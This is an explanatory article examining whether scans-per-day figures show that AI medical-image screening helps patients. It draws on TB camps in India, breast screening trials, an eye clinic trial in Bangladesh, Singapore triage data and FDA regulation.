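# Scans per day as evidence for AI screening: throughput, error rates, workflow and patient outcomes

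## What scans per day measure, and how a screening test is judged

AI screening systems are programs that analyse medical images, such as chest X-rays and mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and score or mark the ones that may show disease. Screening means offering a test to a group of people, most of whom feel well, in the hope of finding a disease early enough to treat it better. Sellers, hospitals and governments often describe these systems by their throughput, the number of scans that a machine, reader or site takes, reads or reports in a given time.

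India's campaign against tuberculosis (TB), an infection that mostly attacks the lungs, provides typical scans-per-day figures. Rajlakshmi Chepuru, a doctor who takes a 1.8 kg handheld X-ray unit to tribal villages in Andhra Pradesh, said her team could take "about 100-150 scans in a single day". She is quoted in *New Devices, Some With AI, Make TB Detection Easier* (2024), a press article reposted by the Indian AI company Qure.ai. Officials in Uttar Pradesh reported around 100 patients a day for each machine, according to ThePrint's *AI-enabled handheld X-ray machines helping in early TB detection*. By July 2025 India had about 500 such units in use and the health ministry planned to buy 1,500 more, according to ThePrint's *Centre to procure 1,500 more handheld X-rays to upscale fight against TB*.

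### What the number counts

Rated capacity is a machine's maximum output on paper. In ThePrint's *AI empowered Portable Handheld X-ray machine boost TB diagnosis*, Rajat Kumar Chaurasia, chief medical officer of Siddharth Nagar district in Uttar Pradesh, gave a capacity of more than 250 examinations a day and actual use of at least 150. Rated figures can be far from what a machine achieves in use. In *Early Evaluation of an Ultra-Portable X-ray System for Tuberculosis Active Case Finding*, Vo, Codlin and colleagues (2021) tested a handheld unit in Vietnam and got 42 exposures on one battery charge, compared with the 100 listed in its manual.

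The number of scans a team takes depends on how many people turn up and how many days the team works. John, Abdulkarim and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing tuberculosis symptom screening to chest X-ray with artificial intelligence*, screened 5,297 people at 66 camps in rural Nigeria, about 80 per camp. A larger project in the slums of Delhi X-rayed 168,568 people at 3,566 camps between July 2025 and March 2026, about 47 per camp, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026). The project had 21 handheld units, according to *Accelerating an end to TB in urban India*, a page by The Union, the international lung-health body that helped to run it. If all 21 were in use throughout, each took about 8,000 scans in nine months, or 29 per calendar day. These figures are consistent with Chepuru's account, which described what her team can manage on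 a day in the field. But a ministry that estimated its yearly scans by multiplying its machines by 150 and then by 365 would overstate the total about fivefold at Delhi's rate.

The number of scans the AI reads is a separate count. In the Mon district of Nagaland, where the district TB officer uses Qure.ai's software, an analysis takes less than a minute on a good network and up to three minutes on a slow one. At three minutes each, 150 images analysed in a row would take seven and a half hours, so a slow network could delay a busy camp even at this step.

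The number of reports completed is another measure. Chepuru's team delivers its images to the nearest radiologist or doctor the next day, or sends them immediately if there is a connection, and that person makes the diagnosis. Her figure therefore counts exposures, not finished reports, and the account does not describe AI reading the images.

Two measures of time are often used in place of these counts. Reporting time runs from when a reader opens a scan to when the report is finished. Turnaround time also includes the wait in the queue, so it can be three weeks for a scan that takes three minutes to report. NHS England's *Diagnostic imaging reporting turnaround times* (2023) measures it from the examination until a verified report is available to the clinician who asked for it. The limits include 4 hours for an emergency CT scan, 3 days for an outpatient with suspected cancer, 7 days for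 other urgent outpatients and 28 days for routine ones.

People who monitor hospitals often measure the wait for a scan but leave out the wait for its report. In *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025), the Royal College of Radiologists complains that patients, clinicians and managers frequently take the scan itself for the end of the process. English waiting-time statistics long covered only the time from referral to scan. When NHS England began to publish the time from scan to report, the figures showed that nearly three-quarters of a million imaging tests in one year, or 1.7% of all tests, had no report within four weeks, according to the College's *Turnaround times* (2023).

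### One scan from the machine to the patient

The Central TB Division's *Installation and operational guidance on ultraportable handheld x-ray device* (2023) sets out the official procedure for an Indian camp. A health worker asks each visitor about symptoms and risk factors, and the radiographer offers an X-ray to anyone who has either. Software then estimates the likelihood that the image shows TB or another abnormality, and a remote reader helps to interpret it. Staff collect sputum from people with symptoms or a suspicious image; anyone who cannot produce a sample gives one the next morning. The samples go to a laboratory for a nucleic acid amplification test (NAAT), which detects the bacterium's genetic material. People who test positive receive treatment.

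Chaurasia says the laboratory test takes 40 minutes to an hour. The journey adds to that time. In Nigeria, for example, John and colleagues' staff collected the results the next day.

Cancer screening has the same structure, but with recall (calling a screened person back for further tests) in place of the sputum sample. The WHO Regional Office for Europe's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) describes a sequence that begins before the scan, with a register of eligible people and an invitation, and continues through testing, referral, diagnosis, treatment and the reporting of outcomes. The guide's central warning is that a programme works only if the health service provides every step.

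A scans-per-day figure covers the image and, where software reads on the spot, the AI output, but not the later steps of screening. In Delhi, the AI flagged 18,377 of the 168,568 people X-rayed. Of those flagged, 16,866 completed the laboratory test, leaving 1,511 without a result. The test confirmed TB in 877 people, or one for every 192 screened, and the Union reports that more than 800 went on to treatment. Measuring patient outcomes would also require follow-up to find how many recovered, and a comparison group to estimate how many of them would have reached a clinic just as soon without the camp. The Delhi figures can't show how many cases the software missed, because the programme offered the laboratory test only to people whose X-rays the software had flagged.

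### How to judge the test itself

A screening test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease.

Suppose a camp screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom have TB, using a test with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The 1% prevalence is slightly higher than the 747 per 100,000 that The Union gives for Delhi, and the sensitivity and specificity are the World Health Organization's targets as John and colleagues cite them.

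| | Has TB | Does not have TB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 297 | 306 |
| Cleared | 1 | 693 | 694 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The test finds nine of the ten people with TB. It also flags 297 people who do not have it, so the positive predictive value is 9 out of 306, or about 3%. At this prevalence, a flag is a reason to run a laboratory test but is far from a diagnosis. If 100 people in 1,000 had TB, the same test would flag 90 of them and 270 people without TB, and the positive predictive value would rise to 25%.

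Chaurasia put the "accuracy" of the handheld test at 90%, which might mean sensitivity or the share of all results that were correct. The share of correct results is nearly useless here, because a machine that cleared everybody would find no TB and still be correct for 990 people out of 1,000, while the test in the table is correct for 702.

Most AI readers give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system flags a scan. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Qure.ai's chest X-ray software, qXR, gives scores between 0.01 and 0.99, and the company suggests a threshold of 0.50. In Nigeria, John and colleagues compared that setting with 0.30. The 0.30 threshold flagged 81 of the 85 people with confirmed TB and required 738 laboratory tests, while the 0.50 threshold flagged 76 and required 424 tests. Which is better depends on the price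 of a test and the harm of a missed case.

The same study shows why it matters which people a percentage is calculated from. Specificity at a threshold of 0.30 was 29.8%, far below the 70% target, but John and colleagues calculated it only from the 1,021 people who gave sputum, all of whom had symptoms or a suspicious score. Only 769 of the 5,297 people screened scored 0.30 or more, so specificity over the whole group was about 87% if nobody in the untested remainder had TB. The sensitivity is also open to doubt, because the team did not test people with low scores and no symptoms, and any TB among them would count as missed.

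In breast screening, the recall rate shows the burden that a threshold places on healthy women. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies in which the recall rate without AI ranged from 2.0% in a Swedish trial to 13.4% at a German centre. The same software will have different effects in programmes whose initial recall rates differ this much.

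### What part the AI plays in the reading

Most organised European breast programmes use double reading. Two radiologists judge each mammogram independently, and if they disagree or both see something suspicious, a consensus meeting or arbitration by a further reader usually decides, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes. A clinic that screens 1,000 women a day therefore needs 2,000 human reads before any arbitration. An AI system that "processes 1,000 scans a day" could replace all of those reads or none of them.

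When the software is used as a detection aid, it marks suspicious areas and the radiologists decide. They still do all 2,000 reads, and each may take as long as before. In one reader study summarised by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, radiologists spent 146 seconds on a mammogram without the aid and 149 seconds with it, while their sensitivity rose from 83% to 86%. Any benefit to patients there would come from better accuracy, which a throughput figure does not measure.

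A triage tool reorders the reading queue or decides how many people read a scan. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, mammograms with the highest risk score went to two radiologists and the rest to one, which cut the screen-reading workload by 44%. At that rate the 2,000 reads would fall to about 1,120. Other triage designs clear the lowest-scoring scans without a human reading them. Across the triage studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, initial reads fell by 44% to 70%.

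The AI can also replace one of the two radiologists as second reader. That leaves 1,000 human reads plus the arbitration of every disagreement, and Sossavi and colleagues warn that this arrangement may simply move the work from reading to arbitration. The rule for handling disagreements can greatly change the recall rate. The German centre's researchers simulated recalling every woman flagged by either the AI or the radiologist, with no arbitration, and the recall rate could have reached 25.5%, nearly double its usual level. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* describes a more cautious design, in which the AI's reading counts only when it matches the first radiologist's, and a second human reads the scan when they disagree.

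When AI is the sole reader, it makes the initial decision without a human reading the scan, so the number of scans read and the cases missed both depend on the AI alone. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* compares this option with standard double reading and with AI replacing one radiologist.

In the Indian accounts, AI is used in a mix of these roles. In Siddharth Nagar, a doctor looks at an abnormal X-ray before the patient goes for a laboratory test. In Delhi, patients flagged by the AI went straight to sputum testing, so the laboratory checked the flagged cases and nobody checked the cleared ones. The Mon district's TB officer described starting treatment after the software's result, though his patients already had symptoms, a laboratory test or a known contact before the X-ray. In Telangana, health workers use DeepCXR, which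 the government has adopted for automated chest X-ray reading, according to The Week's *AI-driven tools used for TB screening under 100-day intensified campaign* (2025). There it reads X-rays on the spot without a radiologist, and a score below 30 counts as clear of TB, according to *Telangana deploys AI-driven handheld X-ray devices to improve TB diagnosis* (Gopal, 2026). A hundred scans a day therefore means up to a hundred human readings in Andhra Pradesh and perhaps none in Telangana. Human readers can also miss errors, since they may accept the machine's output too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

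People draw three different conclusions from figures like these. Some see high volume as a benefit in itself. They argue that where there is no radiologist or X-ray machine within a day's travel, each additional person screened is someone the health system would not otherwise have reached.

Others count speed as a benefit only once studies have shown that the faster system is at least as accurate as the reading it replaces. After that, they see no need to wait for years of follow-up before using it.

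On the most demanding view, only patient outcomes count, because a fast and accurate reading can still leave patients no better off. A programme would have to show earlier treatment, less serious illness or fewer deaths.

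## The case that screening more people is itself a benefit

Supporters of high-volume screening point out that most debates about medical AI compare the software with a good radiologist. In a village without a radiologist, the alternative is no reading, or one that arrives after the patient has gone home, and an imperfect test can be better than either.

Arithmetic supports their argument. The number of cases a programme can expect to find is the number of people screened, times the prevalence, times the sensitivity of the test. Suppose again that 1,000 people attend a camp and ten of them have TB. A radiologist with 95% sensitivity who has time for only 200 of the films will find about two cases. Software with 90% sensitivity that reads all 1,000 will find nine, and even with 20% sensitivity it would find slightly more than the radiologist.

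Comparing screening with no test ignores people who would have reached a clinic anyway. According to Smith (2026), in *WHO report*, an estimated 10.6 million people developed TB in 2025, and health services diagnosed and reported 8.4 million of them (79%). The other 2.2 million include some patients whom doctors diagnosed but never reported. For many people, then, a screening camp brings forward a diagnosis they would eventually have received, which still matters because TB is infectious. Patients who are diagnosed and start treatment are also usually cured, with a success rate of about 90% for drug-susceptible TB.

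### Evidence that wider screening finds more TB

Supporters most often cite a figure from India's national TB survey of 2019 to 2021. Nearly 43% of the cases would have gone undetected without a chest X-ray, according to Science Chronicle's *Chest X-ray interpretation using AI can detect more TB cases*, first printed in The Hindu in 2023. At that rate, a camp that only asked about symptoms would find about six in every ten cases. This supports using X-rays, whether a person or AI reads them. The argument for AI is that there are too few people to read the extra films.

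The article also describes a 2014–2017 screening campaign in Ca Mau, Vietnam, that offered everyone over 15 a molecular test for TB. By 2018 TB was less common there than in areas where patients had to come forward themselves. The campaign is the best support here for the premise that testing a whole community reduces disease, though it used no AI.

The closest match to the no-test comparison comes from Nigeria. *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence* compared X-ray plus AI with the symptom questions health workers traditionally ask. X-ray plus AI found more cases at a lower cost per case.

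Vendors make this case most strongly. Shibu Vijayan of Qure.ai told Science Chronicle that "a digital solution that is not at scale will not make any impact". His company's software had screened more than 100,000 X-rays at nine Mumbai hospitals by December 2022, and the article reports a 13% gain in TB cases found. It also projects that AI in all 730 of India's district hospitals could find about 80,000 unsuspected cases a year among 280,000 X-rays taken for other reasons. That would mean TB in more than one X-ray in four. At Delhi's rate of one case per 192 people, the same X-rays would yield about 1,500 cases. The number of X-rays also looks wrong, since it comes to roughly one per hospital per day.

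Public health bodies make the case more carefully. The World Health Organization (WHO) said in 2025 that screening was not yet widespread enough to close the gap in case detection, and named the shortage of cheap, accurate tools as the main obstacle. At a lung-health conference that year, Guy Marks, president of The Union, said the challenge was to get the new tools to the people who need them most. *AI tools poised to transform global TB detection* (2025) reported his remark and also quoted Ketho Angami of India's Access to Rights and Knowledge Foundation, who warned that relying on such tools is risky until good data support their accuracy.

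### What WHO recommended

In 2021, WHO recommended that TB screening programmes may use computer-aided detection software "in place of human readers" for digital chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and the certainty of the evidence is low, according to BIGG-REC, a database of health-guideline recommendations. WHO kept the same wording in a 2025 guideline on TB and other illnesses.

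WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains the guideline group's reasoning. The group looked at three products with the brand names hidden. Evaluators had set each product to the threshold at which it detected 90% of confirmed TB, then compared its specificity with that of human readers in the same studies. Results for both the software and the readers varied widely from place to place, and the two ranges overlapped so much that the group saw little difference between them. Members added that in many places a general practitioner with no radiology training reads the film. The studies used better readers, so they may understate how well the software compares with ordinary practice.

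The WHO group first wanted software to perform about as well as human readers, so its reasoning doesn't rest on throughput alone. It then considered volume as a further advantage, because software could extend chest X-ray screening to places without radiologists.

The software they assessed could not detect lung disease other than TB, which a human reader might notice. The recommendation does not cover children under 15 or X-rays taken from the side. The group considered screening separately from the triage of patients who come to a clinic with symptoms, partly because under 5% of people screened typically have TB, compared with 10% to 20% of those patients.

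In June 2025 WHO extended the list of products after an independent evaluation. Six met its standard, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO repeated that anyone who screens positive needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

### What a reading costs in India

Cheaper readings let the same budget cover more people. In a government-funded study, *Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray interpretation tools for TB screening*, Raval, Parmar and colleagues (2025) compared two Indian products, qXR and Genki, with radiologists. Reading one film cost 100 rupees with a radiologist, 30 with qXR and 22 with Genki. The radiologist's figure assumes five minutes per film. At two minutes it would fall to about 50 rupees, still more than either product.

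The study's headline results are much weaker than these prices. Raval and colleagues calculated an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the extra cost of a new method divided by its extra benefit, and they measured benefit in interpreted films rather than TB cases found. They reported that qXR saved 9,865 rupees per interpreted film, which makes no sense when a radiologist's reading costs 100. They also reported that Genki, the cheapest per film, cost 11,287 rupees more. This is probably because the model's cost entries grow with the number of people in each group, and the groups were very unequal, with 93,486 people for Genki, 6,281 for qXR and 2,731 for the radiologists.

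In the model, about 85% of the people screened also test positive, and about 96% of those who test positive have TB. In Delhi, the software flagged 11% of people, and about 5% of the flagged people who took the laboratory test had TB. A later review, *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*, restated the qXR ratio as a saving "per case detected", but Raval and colleagues did not measure savings per case.

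The conclusion may still hold. Raval and colleagues pooled published accuracy figures and got 90% sensitivity and 68% specificity for qXR, against 89% and 50% for radiologists. In the camp of 1,000 people with ten TB cases, either would find about nine of the cases. But about 508 people would be sent for a laboratory test after a radiologist's reading, compared with about 324 after qXR's. Reading the scans would cost 30,000 rupees with qXR and 100,000 with a radiologist. The radiologists' accuracy is the weakest part of this comparison because it comes from a single published study.

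The same review describes a model from the Philippines, which estimated that AI reading would find 1,197 more TB cases and prevent 55 deaths over ten years compared with human readers, at about 9% lower cost per facility. These are projections, but cases found and deaths prevented are the right things to estimate.

### Patients per hour in a Bangladeshi eye clinic

The best evidence that AI can raise the number of patients a clinic serves comes from research on diabetic eye disease, in which diabetes damages the retina. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial at a non-profit hospital in Rangpur with three retina specialists. Abramoff is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, which makes the software.

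The team randomised clinic days, 51 as AI days and 54 as control days. Every day, eligible patients had their retinas photographed and the software analysed the images. On control days, all of them then saw a specialist, whatever the software's result. On AI days, patients the software cleared went home with advice to have an eye examination in three months, and only the rest saw a specialist. The specialists did not know which kind of day it was.

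The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetes patients per specialist hour on AI days and 1.14 on control days, a rise of 40%. Specialists worked at the same pace on both, seeing 1.12 diabetes patients an hour (858 in 763 hours on AI days and 920 in 819 hours on control days). The whole increase came from 331 patients who finished their visit with the software alone.

That is still a gain for a clinic with more patients than it can see. Specialists saw sicker trial patients on AI days, with an average severity score of 2.80 compared with 1.06 on control days. But they did not schedule more treatments. They scheduled 0.61 a day with AI and 0.70 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Supporters of screening more people would have hoped that the freed time would uncover more people who needed treatment, but in this trial it did not.

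Judged against a human grader, the software had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 84.0%. Those figures imply that roughly five of the 331 people it sent home had disease that warranted referral to a specialist.

Abramoff and colleagues chose this clinic because demand far exceeded capacity and patients came without appointments. In a clinic that books its patients, visits per hour would rise only if staff opened more slots. Elsewhere, AI may help by reaching people who skip the eye test. In a randomised trial, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) found that AI examinations increased both screening and follow-up (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*).

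### Films per hour at Changi General Hospital

Unlike village camps, hospital radiology departments have readers, but too few of them. Changi General Hospital in Singapore reported 145,063 chest X-rays in the year to April 2024, and it usually reads them in order of arrival, whether or not they are urgent.

Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had eight radiologists there report 1,054 chest X-rays twice. The first time they worked without AI, in order of arrival. Four weeks later they reported the same films with AI, which put the most urgent first and drafted a report by listing its findings for the radiologist to accept or reject. The median reporting time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. Converted to films per hour, the medians look like this:

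| Type of film, as the AI sorted them | Films | Without AI | With AI | Films per hour, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,054 | 2 min | 32 s | 30 and 113 |
| Normal | 415 | 2 min | 12 s | 30 and 300 |
| Non-urgent | 169 | 2 min | 33 s | 30 and 109 |
| Urgent | 442 | 2 min | 55 s | 30 and 65 |
| Critical | 28 | 3 min | 1 min 56 s | 20 and 31 |

The rate of 300 an hour applies only to normal films, and a radiologist with a mixed list would be much slower. Weighting each median reading time by its share of the films gives about 100 an hour overall. The true rate is probably lower, because a few slow films pull the average reading time above the median. If every chest X-ray at the hospital took 32 seconds instead of 2 minutes, reading a year's worth would take about 1,300 hours rather than 4,800. The difference is roughly the work of two full-time radiologists, which shows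 why managers find these results attractive.

Nobody checked the reports against an independent standard, so the study can't show whether the faster reports were as accurate as the slower ones. Sridharan and colleagues point out that radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 47% of cases and added one in 3%, and they take this as a sign of vigilance. These figures show that the radiologists were not simply accepting everything, but they measure disagreement with the software, not how often either was right. A radiologist who spends 12 seconds on a film that the AI marks as normal also has little time to find what it missed.

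The time comparison also has weaknesses. All the radiologists read without AI first and with it second, so any memory of the films after four weeks would make reading with AI look faster. They had to use the reporting tool, which would be optional in ordinary work. Two different computer systems recorded the times, and the unaided times seem to be recorded in whole minutes and the AI-assisted times in fractions of a minute.

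Sridharan and colleagues also reported a fall in average turnaround time from 876 minutes to 82. They measured it from the start of the radiologist's reporting session, not from the scan, and they note that it is not a patient's waiting time. Much of the fall cannot come from faster reading. The same radiologists read the same films both times, and their average reporting time fell by 77%, which should have cut turnaround to about a quarter, but it fell to less than a tenth. Putting urgent films first can't account for the difference, because the normal films, which now came last, also had their reports about 90% sooner. An average of more than 14 hours from the start of a session suggests that the first-round turnaround times included time the radiologists spent doing something else.

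Other studies give mixed results. Sridharan and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised trial by Hwang and colleagues in emergency patients, in which AI made no significant difference to the efficiency of reading chest X-rays. They also cite a study of prostate MRI in which AI made the process longer.

### When the argument holds

More scans help patients only if reading the scans is what delays their care. In the Rangpur clinic, the specialists' time was the limit, so taking patients off their list let the clinic serve more people. In many TB camps, the slow step is the sputum test, so reading scans faster doesn't help. It is just as unclear whether faster reading helps in hospitals that have radiologists, where the LungIMPACT trial examined whether AI prioritisation of chest X-rays gets patients to a CT scan sooner.

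The errors also have to be tolerable. Where nobody would have been tested, a missed case leaves the patient about as well off as before, unless the all-clear persuades them to ignore a cough that would have taken them to a clinic. A false alarm leads to a sputum test and perhaps a second journey. These burdens are small compared with untreated TB, so the argument is strong for TB. It would be weaker for a disease in which a false alarm leads to a biopsy. It is also weaker for people who come to a clinic because they are ill, since an error by the software might deny them a proper diagnosis they could otherwise have had.

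Finally, the later steps need enough capacity for the people whom screening finds. A Médecins Sans Frontières project in Tondo, a poor, crowded part of Manila, ran into this limit. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how the team first set the AI threshold to refer as many people for sputum tests as the on-site radiologists had, about 35%. Referrals soon reached 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold. Eight months later, when referrals were at 32.6% and 4.9% of people screened had confirmed TB, it raised the threshold again. Referrals dropped below 25%, and the share with confirmed TB fell to 4.2%.

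Per 1,000 people screened, the higher threshold led to at least 76 fewer laboratory tests and seven fewer cases found, if the people screened before and after were alike. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on whether the team could screen more people. With 1,000 laboratory tests available, the lower threshold would cover about 3,070 people and find 150 cases, while the higher one would cover at least 4,000 and find about 168. So when tests are scarce and there are plenty of people to screen, higher throughput does lead to more cases found. However, people with TB who score just under the threshold go home untested. Carnimeo's *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* reports that staff in Tondo told interviewers the software had increased their screening capacity and streamlined their work.

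New tests may ease the limit. WHO now recommends a class of TB test that small clinics can run, tongue swabs for people who cannot produce sputum, and pooling several people's samples in one test to save money. The later steps are harder to fund. *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026) reports that worldwide funding for TB prevention, diagnosis and treatment reached $6.6 billion in 2025, 30% of the annual target for 2027. The shortfall is worst for the patients who are hardest to treat. In 2025, about 370,000 people developed TB resistant to rifampicin, the most effective first-line drug, and Smith reports that only 42% of that number started treatment.

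## The case that speed counts once accuracy is shown

In organised breast screening, unlike in a village without a radiologist, the alternative to AI is two trained readers. People who want AI's accuracy shown first do not also ask for a new trial that counts deaths, because researchers have already run such trials of screening itself and the software replaces only one part of a programme that works.

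They also argue that a trial measuring deaths takes many years, and makers release new versions in the meantime, so the results could apply to a product that is no longer sold.

### The argument step by step

Specialists who assess medical tests call this reasoning linked evidence, because it joins the results of separate studies into a chain. For mammography it has four premises and a conclusion:

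1. Mammography screening reduces deaths from breast cancer.
2. The AI reads mammograms at least as accurately as the current readers.
3. The cancers it finds are of the same kind as those the current readers find, so treating them does as much good.
4. The rest of the programme, including the radiologists who still read, works as before.
5. Therefore the programme with AI prevents as many deaths, and the reading time it saves is a gain.

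The evidence for the first premise, that screening reduces deaths, is good for breast cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews estimating that breast cancer deaths fall by roughly 20% to 40% among women invited to screening, though researchers still dispute the size of the benefit and how it compares with the harms. For a disease without such evidence, the argument that speed counts lacks its first premise, however accurate the software.

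The second premise can fail when the population or equipment differs from that in the software's original tests, or when the human readers are better. A system that matches one radiologist may still be less accurate than two radiologists with arbitration. The most direct test is to have the AI and the radiologists read the same mammograms, as the ScreenTrustCAD study in Sweden did with 55,581 women. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI was non-inferior for cancer detection, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

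The third premise matters because a programme can keep the same sensitivity and still prevent fewer deaths. Suppose a programme finds 500 cancers in 100,000 women without AI and 500 with it, but 50 of those found with AI are slow-growing tumours that take the place of 50 dangerous ones. Sensitivity is the same, but the programme with AI prevents fewer deaths. Some of the slow-growing tumours would be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused symptoms or death. Some evidence points the other way. In a Dutch study that Ciurescu and colleagues describe, the cancers that only the AI had flagged were more often invasive, and larger, when they were eventually diagnosed, but the reviewers leave open whether acting on such flags would lower mortality or mainly add overdiagnosis and recalls.

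The fourth premise depends on how people behave. Connie Lehman, a breast radiologist at Mass General Brigham in Boston, asked in an interview with AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, whether it would be safe if radiologists came to barely look at the cases that software had ranked as low risk. An earlier generation of detection software did not improve accuracy when radiologists used it in ordinary practice.

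Even if all four premises hold, saving reading time helps only if staff use the time well. In the Bangladeshi eye clinic, the specialists spent the time they saved on sicker patients but did not schedule more treatments.

### How regulators use the reasoning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a shorter chain of evidence. Its 510(k) route lets a maker sell a new device by showing that it is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, without needing a new clinical trial. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the agency's list in September 2026, of which 1,553 (96%) had come by this route. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial.

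Software that sorts scans by urgency has its own FDA category, "radiological computer aided triage and notification software". The agency created it by an order of 13 February 2018, and it entered the federal regulations in January 2020 (FDA 2020). Under the definition in the eCFR, the online edition of those regulations, the software analyses an image and notifies named clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting. It does not mark anything on the image or remove any scan from the reading queue. According to FDA's *Product Classification*, it gives the clinician no other information from its analysis. Recent products in the category include Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage, Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke and qER-CTA from Qure.ai.

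Makers must test the software's accuracy without a clinician's input. The test set needs enough cases from important groups, such as disease stages and scanner types, to estimate accuracy for each with a confidence interval. Makers must publish these results in the labelling, along with the situations in which the software may fail.

Makers of triage software must show that it "will provide effective triage". The regulation gives improved time to review as an example, but sets no minimum time saving or sensitivity and requires no evidence about patients' health. The implied reasoning is that earlier review leads to prompter treatment, which helps in an emergency. Makers of software that helps clinicians detect or diagnose disease must instead show that clinicians similar to the intended users read scans better with it.

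Software used as this category describes changes the order in which scans are read but not how many, because every scan stays in the queue. Achieving the labour saving in the linked-evidence argument therefore requires a different kind of authorisation. Mohammad Elhakim of Odense University Hospital in Denmark told AuntMinnie that clearing normal mammograms without a radiologist would require approval as an autonomous device. As far as he knew, no mammography product had that approval.

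Europe may have gone further. Blake (2026) reported in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that Vara received a European certificate in September 2026 allowing its software to report normal mammograms without direct review by a radiologist. In their review, published the same month, Ciurescu and colleagues found that none of the 26 studies proposed AI as the sole reader, and concluded that there was no evidence for replacing radiologists altogether.

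The number of authorised devices is a poor guide to how many products can read scans accurately. Mesko counted 1,230 radiology devices on the FDA's list, about three-quarters of the total. The count covers decisions up to 29 June 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page warns that the list is not comprehensive, because staff find devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. The radiology entries also include MRI scanners, ultrasound machines and software for planning radiotherapy, which do not read screening scans.

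### Does accuracy transfer to a new programme?

A hospital that buys a product based on published studies assumes that it will perform as well on the hospital's own patients. Ciurescu and colleagues tested that assumption with 14 studies covering 1,214,885 mammography examinations and 9,392 cancers. They compared the studies by area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen woman with cancer higher than a randomly chosen woman without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

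The pooled AUC was 0.890, so the average system would rank about 89 pairs in 100 correctly. The 95% confidence interval, which expresses the uncertainty about that average, was 0.858 to 0.915. The 95% prediction interval is more useful to a programme about to adopt AI, because it gives the range in which the result of one new study would be expected to fall. That range was 0.731 to 0.960. A system at the bottom of it would rank 27 pairs in 100 wrongly, and a system at the top would rank four in 100 wrongly.

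The 14 studies covered different products in different countries, so the interval reflects both kinds of variation and is not a forecast for any one product. A buyer who has chosen a product and has results from a similar programme could reasonably expect a narrower range.

The reviewers could not explain most of the spread. Newer studies did not report better accuracy than older ones, and studies of hand-picked sets with extra cancers had almost the same pooled AUC (0.891) as studies of ordinary screening populations (0.889). The largest difference was between regions. Four European cohorts averaged 0.928, with no more variation than expected by chance, while six studies from outside Europe and North America averaged 0.840. Supporters could take the European result as a sign that accuracy transfers well between similar programmes, although three of the four cohorts tested systems developed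 on European data. The reviewers also caution that they cannot separate the effect of region from that of product, software version or reading method.

The second premise also requires a comparison with current readers, and only three of the 14 studies measured radiologists' AUC on the same examinations. The AI scored higher in two of them, with 0.840 against an average of 0.814 for 101 radiologists in an international reader study, and 0.800 against 0.740 in South Korea. In Western Australia the AI scored 0.830 and the radiologists 0.930, but the radiologists probably had an advantage because the researchers used past screening records. A woman whom only the AI would have flagged had no biopsy at the time, so her cancer would count only if it was found later.

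AUC also leaves out the threshold, so two systems with the same AUC can perform very differently at the setting a programme uses. In the nine studies that allowed the calculation, average sensitivity was 73.3% and average specificity 92.4%, so the software did not flag about one cancer in four. Ciurescu and colleagues consider this comparable to a single radiologist but well short of double reading with arbitration. Individual results ranged from 58.9% sensitivity and 97.9% specificity in a British study to 93.0% sensitivity and 76.3% specificity in an American one. Much of that difference comes from the choice of threshold. Some researchers matched the software's specificity to that of a human reader, others used the vendor's setting, and two chose the threshold that worked best on the data they were testing, which inflates the result.

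### Why the workload saving is a setting

Vendors often quote the share of readings that their software saves. Published figures for breast screening include 44.2% in the Swedish MASAI trial, 41.4% in Western Australia, 38.3% to 43.7% across three British regions and 62.6% in a Danish simulation. Ciurescu and colleagues declined to average these figures. They argue that the operator determines the saving by choosing the triage threshold, so an average would wrongly present it as a property of the technology.

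Suppose a programme normally assigns two readers to every woman, but assigns fewer to women who score below a threshold. If arbitration is left out, the proportion of readings saved depends only on the share of women below the threshold and how many readers they keep.

| Women below the threshold | Reads saved if they have one reader | Reads saved if they have none |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 30% |
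| 60% | 30% | 60% |
| 90% | 45% | 90% |

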